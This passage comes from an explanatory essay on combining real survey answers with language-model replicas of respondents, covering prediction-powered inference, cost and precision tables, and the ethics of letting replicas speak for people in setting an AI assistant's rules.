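- *λ* is the weight the replicas get. At 0 the formula ignores them, and at 1 it applies the full correction.

With λ at 1, the example gives 50 + (62 − 58), or 54%. The four-point difference between the two groups of replicas suggests that the 100 people asked happened to be less keen on reporting than the rest of the panel. The replicas affect the estimate only through this difference, so if every replica were another ten points too high, both replica averages would rise by ten and the estimate would stay the same.

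Simulated answers add little to the estimate if they track differences between people poorly. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) derives the best weight to give them when estimating an average. The weight is the covariance between real and simulated answers, divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the simulated answers, where n people gave real answers and N others were only simulated. In the example, if real and simulated answers have a correlation of 0.6 across people, the best weight is about 0.56 and the estimate is 52.2%. If the correlation is 0.2, the weight falls to about 0.19 and the estimate is 50.7%, which is close to the estimate from the real answers alone.

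The idea is older than language models. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians have long used equivalent formulas, under other names, to combine a small survey with information they already had about everyone else.

### How much it saves

With the best weight, the correction multiplies the variance of the estimated average by 1 − r² × N/(N + n), where *n* is the number of people asked, *N* is the number simulated, and *r* is the correlation across people between real and simulated answers. The figures in the table below are calculated from this formula, not taken from a study. They assume 100 people asked and 952 simulated, on a yes/no question that divides people evenly. Broska and colleagues' *effective sample size* is the number of people a researcher would have to ask to get the same precision without a simulation.

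| Correlation across people | Variance saved | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 | 9.8 points |
| 0.20 | 4% | 104 | 9.6 points |
| 0.40 | 14% | 117 | 9.1 points |
| 0.60 | 33% | 148 | 8.0 points |
| 0.80 | 58% | 238 | 6.4 points |

The second row matches the average correlation in Peng and colleagues' 19 new studies, where 952 replicas would have been worth about four extra people. The fourth row is close to Kinzinger and Hartmann's best result, which was on questions from the same survey as the prompt. Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 for their combined replicas on survey questions with ordered answers, but this is an estimate of the correlation between underlying opinions. The saving depends on the correlation between the answers themselves, which is probably somewhat lower.

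More replicas would add little. With an unlimited number, the effective sample size would be 104 at a correlation of 0.20 and 156 at 0.60.

Published gains are modest too. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. That implies a correlation of about 0.35 under the formula above. Hullman and colleagues also cite a study that used 100 human responses from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%.

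Better models could raise these figures, but *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a blog post on the same research, notes that noise in human behaviour limits how well any model can predict it. If people's answers to a question correlate only 0.5 with their own answers two weeks later, even an ideal replica could reduce the variance in this example by no more than about 45%.

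### Why more replicas don't fix the average

Without any real answers to correct them, replicas have a more serious problem, which is the error in their averages. In Peng and colleagues' studies it was typically 0.352 standard deviations, or 0.12 when squared. The average of a random sample of *n* people has an expected squared error of 1/n in the same units, which is how they arrive at their comparison with asking about ten people. (The exact figure is nearer eight.)

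As in Morris and colleagues' test with invented respondents, adding more replicas barely helps, because their answers share a lean. Suppose replicas' answers vary as much as people's and lean by 0.352 standard deviations. The squared error is then 0.124 + 1/N:

| Number of answers | Typical error, replicas | Typical error, people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
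| 1,000,000 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

On questions like these, asking 100 people gives a much better average than any number of uncorrected replicas.

Park and colleagues' combined replicas were off by 0.16 standard deviations on the General Social Survey. By the same arithmetic, they were about as accurate as a sample of 39 people, compared with about 10 for demographic personas. But a developer still has to ask people to find out in which direction the replicas are biased on a new question, and by how much.

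### When the correction fails

The most important assumption is that the people asked are a random draw from the same population as the people simulated, because the correction uses the replicas' error for the people asked to estimate their error for the people simulated. Suppose the developer emails the whole panel and uses the first 100 replies, which come mostly from office workers. The office workers' replicas might be eight points too high while the plant workers' replicas are 20 points too low. The correction would then lower the plant workers' figure, which is already too low.

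Even if a developer draws names at random, some people won't reply, so those who do may not be a random sample. Hullman and colleagues describe a method for non-random samples that combines the correction with extra weight for underrepresented kinds of people. It works if the researchers have correctly modelled either who replies or how people answer, but they may have done neither. If the panel itself has too few early school leavers, a random draw from it will too.

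The model must also not have been trained on the participants' answers. If it had memorised the answers of the 100 people asked, their replicas would look accurate and the correction would be too small. Having seen the question before matters much less, because any bias this causes should affect both groups of replicas.

The developer also needs enough real answers to set the weight. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that their method always improves on using the real answers alone, but Mani and colleagues show that this guarantee holds only for large samples. With few people, the estimated weight may be so far off that the replicas make the result worse. For answers that follow a bell curve, the replicas help only if the correlation between their answers and the real ones exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of people asked. At a correlation of 0.20, that means asking at least 28 people.

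This threshold matters most for small groups. If plant workers make up a tenth of the panel, a random draw of 100 people includes about ten of them. A separate correction for the workers would then help only if the correlation within that group were above 0.35. So the method is least useful for the groups that replicas may represent worst, unless the developer surveys extra members of those groups.

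Hullman and colleagues ask whether, even when every assumption holds, researchers with enough human data to estimate the bias would be just as satisfied with that data alone. At a correlation of 0.20, they probably would. The correction also improves only estimates of averages and similar statistics, so it can't show what any one of the 952 people would have said.

### The cost of an interview panel

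Unlike a demographic persona, every interview replica requires interviewing a real person. The correction needs both a person's real answer and their replica's answer, so the 100 people asked have to come from the interviewed panel. An interview panel can therefore save money only if the developer uses it for many surveys.

A panel of 1,052 people costs $63,120 at the $60 that Park and colleagues paid each participant. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026), a guide to software for these studies, states that a typical survey response "might cost several dollars". The estimates below assume $3 for each short survey and ignore the cost of running the model. The saving is what the developer would have paid to get the same precision from people alone, minus what it pays the people it still asks.

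| How the developer uses the panel | Saving per survey | Surveys needed to recover $63,120 |
|---|---|---|
| Replicas replace all 1,052 people | $3,156 | 20 |
| Asks 500 people, correlation 0.60 | $349 | about 180 |
| Asks 100 people, correlation 0.60 | $145 | about 440 |
| Asks 500 people, correlation 0.20 | $32 | about 2,000 |
| Asks 100 people, correlation 0.20 | $11 | about 5,600 |

The first row shows full replacement, which looks excellent because the calculation counts a replica's answer as equal to a person's. If the replicas' average is only as informative as an average from 39 people, as on the General Social Survey, each survey saves $117 and it takes about 540 surveys to recover the cost of the panel.

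The results depend on the ratio between the two prices. If a short survey cost $6, the panel would need half as many surveys to recover its cost. Asking about half the panel each time recovers the cost soonest, but each member would then have to answer about 86 of 180 surveys.

Reusing the panel also tends to lower the correlation. Park and colleagues write that collecting such detailed information makes sense when it is relevant to the later questions, but wouldn't be worthwhile if the interview covered fashion and the task concerned exercise. A developer could probably find 20 surveys on subjects close to those in a life story. By the 180th survey, many questions would be about subjects the interviews didn't cover, and some of the interviews would be years old.

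A developer with 300,000 test scenarios could fill 30,000 surveys of ten scenarios each, enough to recover the cost of the interviews even at a correlation of 0.20. But having 100 people answer each survey would cost $9 million in total, and each panel member would have to complete about 2,850 surveys. No developer will ask people about every scenario, so the developer needs a way to choose which ones to ask about.

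The less closely simulated answers track real ones, the less they must cost to save money. The free software package ppi_py includes Broska and colleagues' method for finding the cheapest mix of real and simulated answers. Its formula implies that when the correlation between the two is 0.20, a simulated answer saves money only if it costs less than about 1% of a real one. At 0.60, the limit is about 11%. If a real answer costs $3, those limits are about 3 cents and 33 cents.

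### Piloting the wording of a question

Simulated respondents can be useful even when they are inaccurate, if the researcher doesn't use their answers as data. Before a survey, researchers often try the questions on a few people to see whether anyone misunderstands them. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this with 50 invented respondents. A language model plays each one and writes out its reasoning before it answers. A second step searches the reasoning for places where respondents understood the question differently.

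One draft question asked how often people thought they had come across online content made or altered by AI. Some simulated respondents answered "rarely" because they doubted they would recognise such content, and others answered "often" because they thought they were good at spotting it. The question therefore measured confidence as well as exposure. Hazra and colleagues argue that a question with several incompatible readings is defective whoever produced the readings, so simulated respondents don't have to resemble real people to reveal the defect.

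The simulation tool produced more new and high-quality criticisms than either human pilots or a model that read the study plan without simulating anyone, and its budget was similar to or smaller than that of the human pilots. Twelve experienced researchers also tried the tool on their own studies and found it useful, but that is a small group, and their approval doesn't show that the revised questions produced better data.

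For the safety-record question, a pilot like this might reveal that respondents could take "refuse to help and do nothing more" to mean either that the assistant refuses only this request or that it stops working for the worker altogether. The developer could then fix the wording before paying anyone.

The main risk is that the pilot misses problems only real people have. A language model doesn't get tired or lose its place in a long sentence, and it has usually been trained on text about subjects that many respondents have never heard of, so a question could pass a simulated pilot and still confuse people who left school early. The tool may also report misreadings that no real person would make, since a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A developer should try the revised wording on a few real people, including some with little schooling.

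Using simulated respondents to compare two wordings of a question is riskier than using them to look for misreadings. Lin and colleagues showed that a simulated respondent can turn into a different kind of person when the text changes, so its answers may differ for reasons unrelated to how people read the two wordings. Simulations also produce too many significant effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in which simulated participants showed significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people, depending on the model.

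### Choosing which cases to put to people

A developer with 1,000 cases and enough money to ask people about 100 could have replicas answer all 1,000, then ask people about the 100 on which the replicas disagree most. The replicas would only have to rank the cases roughly, and the developer would still rely only on people's judgments for those 100.

Simulations are better at ranking than at measuring, but their rankings are least reliable where differences are small. In one set of social experiments that Hullman and colleagues describe, simulations got the direction of 10 of 12 effects right, and both errors were on smaller effects. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers publish simulated rankings beside the eventual human results, so that others can learn how far to trust such rankings in each field.

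Replicas could mislead the developer on the 900 cases that people never see. Replicas agree with each other too often, so a case that divides the public may look settled. If they also repeat the rules their base model learned in training, they may agree with each other most about the developer's own rules, including unpopular ones. The developer couldn't detect these errors from the results, because there would be no human answers to compare them with.

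The developer can check whether the replicas miss divisive cases by also asking people about some cases chosen at random. Suppose it has 1,000 cases and picks 80 because the replicas disagree on them, then 20 at random from the other 920. If people are divided on three of those 20, the replicas have probably missed about 140 divisive cases. The sample is small, so the real number could be anywhere from about 30 to 350, but even 30 missed cases would be worth knowing about.

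A developer might also use replicas to choose which people to ask, for example by calling those whose replicas gave unusual answers. This could turn up arguments that a random sample of 100 would miss, but the people called would no longer be a random sample. The developer could still correct the average if it gave every panel member a known, nonzero chance of being chosen and gave less weight to people who were more likely to be chosen.

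Replicas can also influence which cases people think to test. Hullman and colleagues warn that researchers may drift towards questions that suit simulation, and cite Messeri and Crockett's phrase for the result, an "illusion of exploratory breadth". A developer might test thousands of neatly written dilemmas and overlook the situations that plant workers would have raised if asked what worries them about the assistant.

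## Would an accurate replica be entitled to speak for the person?

Suppose a replica always gave the answer its person would have given. A developer could then put the falsified safety record to replicas of 1,000 people and learn exactly how many would refuse, how many would warn and how many would report, without asking any of those people.

Whether that matters depends on how the developer uses the answers. It could treat them as evidence and weigh them alongside the law and the risk of false accusations, or it could count each one as that person's vote and adopt whichever rule wins.

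Accuracy alone would not entitle a replica to speak for the person. A woman can authorise her brother to vote for her at a shareholders' meeting, and his vote counts even if he misjudges what she wanted. Her twin sister can't vote for her without being authorised, even if she knows exactly what the woman would choose. The arguments against giving replicas the authority to speak for people concern consent, discussion, the power to object, and the standing of the people affected.

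### Consent to each new question

People who take a survey can skip a question, but a replica answers questions its person has never seen. In *Simulacrum of Stories*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 qualitative researchers about using language models as research participants. The interviewees were surprised at first by how familiar the models' stories sounded, but after longer conversations they objected that the method takes away participants' consent and agency.

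That objection is strongest when a model simulates a member of a community that has agreed to nothing. An interview replica is at least based on someone who agreed to be interviewed. A perfect replica would also refuse any question its person would refuse, but predicting that someone would agree is different from getting their agreement. Even if you are sure your neighbour would lend you their ladder or their car, you might reasonably borrow the ladder while they are out, but you probably shouldn't take the car.

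People sometimes consent in advance to uses they can't foresee, as when patients donate tissue for future medical research. Park and colleagues told participants that the models would try to simulate how they might behave in particular situations or answer survey questions, but did not list the questions. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI copies of people, recommends that consent cover how researchers may use someone's life story, for how long, and how the person can revoke permission. For example, a plant worker might let her replica answer questions about AI at work for two years, but never for her employer or as a vote.

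Consent in advance is the only practical kind, because just reading 300,000 scenarios to approve each question would take each person more than two working years. Such consent seems sufficient if the developer uses the answers as evidence. It is a much weaker basis for counting them as votes, because people would be giving up their say on rules that nobody has written yet.

### Changing one's mind through discussion

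In a jury or a citizens' assembly, people hear evidence and one another's arguments before they decide. A developer could have replicas hold the discussion instead. If the replicas reproduced the discussion perfectly, the developer would learn what the people would have concluded.

A replica may accurately predict what a person would conclude after a debate, but the person has not yet reached that conclusion. Suppose 40% of a town's residents support banning cars from the main street, and a public meeting would raise support to 60%. If the council holds the meeting only among replicas and then imposes the ban, still only 40% of residents will support it. They will all have to live with a decision based on arguments they never heard, and the council will still have to persuade them.

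There may also be no single conclusion that a person would have reached. Brunet points out that even a perfect copy would drift away from its original, because different things would happen to each. Brunet therefore suggests judging an older copy by whether the person could plausibly have come to give its answers, instead of whether they match what the person actually did. That test is reasonable when the answers are used as evidence, but it doesn't work for a vote. Dmitri might plausibly support the ban after one conversation and oppose it after another, and a replica can't determine which position he actually reached.

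Existing replicas are far from this standard, as the HugAgent tests of changed conditions showed.

### Objecting to how one is represented

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, considers whether language models could give impartial advice about justice, since they learn from writing by many kinds of people and have no class, race or nationality of their own. Neuman thinks they could help, provided the people affected can correct how a model represents them, challenge how much weight it gives their views, and take part in the institutions that act on its advice.

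Even if a replica answered exactly as the person would, the person could still object to how the developer used the answers. The developer chooses the question, the options and how to add up the results. A plant worker who would choose "warn" might be appalled that the developer counted her as someone who tolerates false safety records. She might also think the assistant should suggest talking to the union, which wasn't an option. If she had taken the survey herself, she could complain to the researchers or a newspaper, but if her replica complained, she might never hear about it.

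People can also disagree about how much each group's opinion should count. Neuman lists population, vulnerability, expertise and past exclusion as possible grounds for giving some groups more weight, and argues that no choice among them is neutral. Suppose plant workers make up a tenth of the town but would suffer most if the valve failed. Perfect replicas could reproduce the workers' views on how much their opinions should count, but the workers themselves would still have no part in the decision.

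Real replicas do make mistakes, and people may mind mistakes about their morals most. Brunet cites five experiments in which people judged moral traits to be more essential to someone's identity than memories. A woman might forgive a replica that got her school wrong, but not one that said she approved of informing on her colleagues. Developers could let people check a sample of their replica's answers, as long as each person gives their own answers first.

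### Decisions made without the people affected

Neuman's central objection is that "people possess not only opinions but political standing". A government that owes a community a consultation can't meet that obligation by asking a model what the community would say.

In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) reviewed proposals to replace human participants in research and product development with language models. The proposals had goals such as lowering costs and making data more diverse. Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing people conflicts with the values behind involving them, which they identify as representation, inclusion and understanding.

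Even if replicas would reach the same decision as the people they simulate, those people lose the ability to check the result. After a close election, the losing side can demand a recount of the ballots. If a council announces that residents' replicas voted for the car ban, a resident who doubts it can only ask the council to run the simulation again. An independent check would mean asking the residents, which would make the replicas' votes unnecessary. This is perhaps the best argument against simulated votes, because it applies even to people who care only about getting the right outcome.

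Taking part also gives people more than the decision itself. At a public meeting, a resident might discover that three neighbours have the same complaint and start a campaign with them. She would miss that chance if her replica attended for her.

The argument is weaker against a private company than against a government. Governments often have a legal duty to consult the public. A company usually has no such duty when it writes rules for a chatbot, and its employees may decide most of them alone. If replicas replace the employees' guesses about what people want, nobody loses a say they previously had. The company would mislead people only if it claimed that the public had chosen the rules. Still, a widely used assistant can affect more people than most town councils, which is a good reason to ask real people about its most important rules.

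### Could a person appoint a replica?

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett and colleagues (2025) trained language models to represent individuals in groups trying to reach consensus. They define digital representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that the decision process produces an equivalent outcome.

By that definition, a perfect replica is a perfect representative. The definition is useful for research, such as comparing decision procedures without assembling a new group each time. But it doesn't cover who appointed the representative or who can dismiss it.

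A developer could add both. Brunet describes a "delegate", a partial copy of a person with a limited task and lifespan, which ends by reporting back to the original. Suppose Asha appoints a replica to answer 50 questions about AI at work. It sends her a report that highlights the ten least certain answers, and she can change any answer before the count. This would take perhaps ten minutes of her time and give her a real say.

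Many people wouldn't read the report. If 90 out of 100 never opened it, the developer would have reviewed answers from 10 people and predicted answers from the other 90. Counting all 100 as votes would treat the 90 people's silence as agreement. A careful developer would report the two groups separately.

### Is an imperfect replica better than silence?

Another argument for replicas is that some people are rarely asked for their opinion. A developer may never hear from cleaners who work at night or people who struggle to read a questionnaire. Even a rough simulation of their views might be better than ignoring them. Marlar and Ritter's *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* lists hard-to-reach populations among the groups whose responses simulations might help to model.

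However, an interview replica requires an interview, so someone has to reach the cleaner at least once. Otherwise the developer has only a demographic persona, which tends to be less accurate for people with low incomes or little education. Cheap simulations could also make developers less likely to look for the real people. A developer might believe it has consulted cleaners after simulating 200 of them, whereas without the simulations it would at least know that it had no information about them.

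The argument works better if the simulation leads the developer to talk to real people. If simulated cleaners object to a rule much more than other simulated people do, the developer can interview some real cleaners about it. If the simulation was wrong, the developer has only done a few unnecessary interviews. It is more of a risk if simulated cleaners accept a rule that real cleaners would object to, because nothing prompts the developer to check.

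Supporters and critics of simulation disagree less about using simulations as evidence than about counting them as votes. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, argue that researchers can already use simulations for pilot and exploratory studies and can overcome the remaining problems. Neuman accepts similar uses in government, such as anticipating objections to a policy, identifying groups it would affect differently, or finding arguments that a debate has neglected.

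### What survey organisations promise

Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that Pew's policy is to survey real people and not to use AI to create or model public opinion. Its American results come from a panel of about 10,000 randomly selected adults. Researchers may use AI to write code or sort written answers into categories, but people choose the topics and interpret the results. Deane presents these rules as part of a commitment to people-centred work, and also stresses accuracy and rigour.

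Pew updated the policy on 28 September 2026, two days before it published Smith and colleagues' poor results for synthetic surveys. Pew doesn't say in the policy that it would accept simulated respondents if later tests went better.

NORC, the research organisation that runs the General Social Survey, also argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data.

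Gallup is more open to replicas. In autumn 2025 it began in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel, and it has been building and testing replicas of them with the company Simile. Marlar and Ritter promise that Gallup will not use simulated answers for its published population estimates, replace real people with replicas in its long-running surveys, or present simulated answers as human ones. They report that the replicas' early answers were close enough to people's to justify further work, particularly on topics the interviews covered, but they give no figures.

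Marlar and Ritter say that any wider use would require demonstrated accuracy, a clear purpose and openness about how Gallup produced the data. Better replicas could therefore lead Gallup to use them more, while Pew would first have to change its policy. Both organisations have a practical reason for caution, because pollsters need public trust to persuade people to answer, and Marlar and Ritter acknowledge that the technology could erode it.

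### Privacy and withdrawal

Park and colleagues worked on their consent procedure with Stanford's ethics board for more than six months. They warned participants that future models might infer more from their data than models could at the time. This risk is unusual because it can grow as models improve, even though the transcript stays the same. For example, a future model might detect signs of an illness that the participant never mentioned.

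Life stories also contain information about other people. The interview script asked about arrests of family members and friends, none of whom had agreed to take part. A participant's replica could answer questions about her brother's arrest.

The researchers promise to remove participants' data on request for only 25 years, so the youngest participants, who were 18, will be about 43 when the promise ends. The oldest was 84, and the researchers don't say whether relatives can withdraw a dead participant's data.

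A replica that consists only of a prompt is easy to remove, because deleting the person's transcript and survey answers deletes the replica. Removing someone from a fine-tuned model is harder, because the model may still reflect what it learned from their answers. The surest solution is to retrain it without those answers.

The participants' consent also rules out commercial use. Stanford holds the data, and Park and colleagues write that nobody has used or will use the interviews or replicas commercially. An AI company that wanted a panel to help write its product's rules would therefore probably have to recruit its own participants and tell them what it planned to ask.

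### How a replica ages

Even an initially perfect replica would become less accurate as the person changed. Suppose someone permanently changes their mind on 4% of questions each year. After ten years, the replica would match only about 66% of their answers.

Nobody knows how quickly a replica's predictions get worse without updates. Gallup plans to measure this for its own replicas. Brunet found no published study in which people talked to a copy of someone over weeks or months to see when they could tell it from the original.

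A replica's answers can also change when the person's views haven't. When Park and colleagues switched to a newer model, for example, a participant's replica could have changed its answer about gun permits only because a company had released that model.

An old replica, like an old opinion poll, can still be useful as evidence if everyone knows its date. But using it to vote would be like counting someone's ballot from a previous election. A developer could ask each panel member a few dozen questions every year and stop using replicas that no longer match their answers. If someone didn't reply, the developer couldn't tell whether their replica was still accurate.

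### A market for simulated people

Companies already sell such simulations. The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 simulated people from the company Simile to study why patients don't take their medicine. Simile's other clients include the consulting group Deloitte and the financial app Wealthfront. In July 2026 Simile announced $200 million in new funding at a valuation of $2 billion.

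Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people, and has since added information from a few million people through Gallup and other partners. The article doesn't identify the 1,000 interviewees or describe what any of these people agreed to. Someone who consented to an interview about their life may not have expected a pharmacy company to question their replica about their prescriptions.

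The head of product told the newspaper that the company's answers are between 85% and 99% accurate, depending on the population and scenario. The article doesn't explain how accuracy was measured or compare the result with simple guessing, so the range means little.

Simile charges partly by the number of simulated people in a panel. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, said, "The larger the panel, the higher the price." A larger panel can include more kinds of people, but it can't correct an error that all the replicas share.

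CVS can test Simile's advice by checking whether more patients collect their prescriptions. A developer that asks replicas how an AI assistant should behave has no comparable test. Sales figures can't show whether plant workers think the assistant should have reported the false record, so the developer would have to ask the workers.
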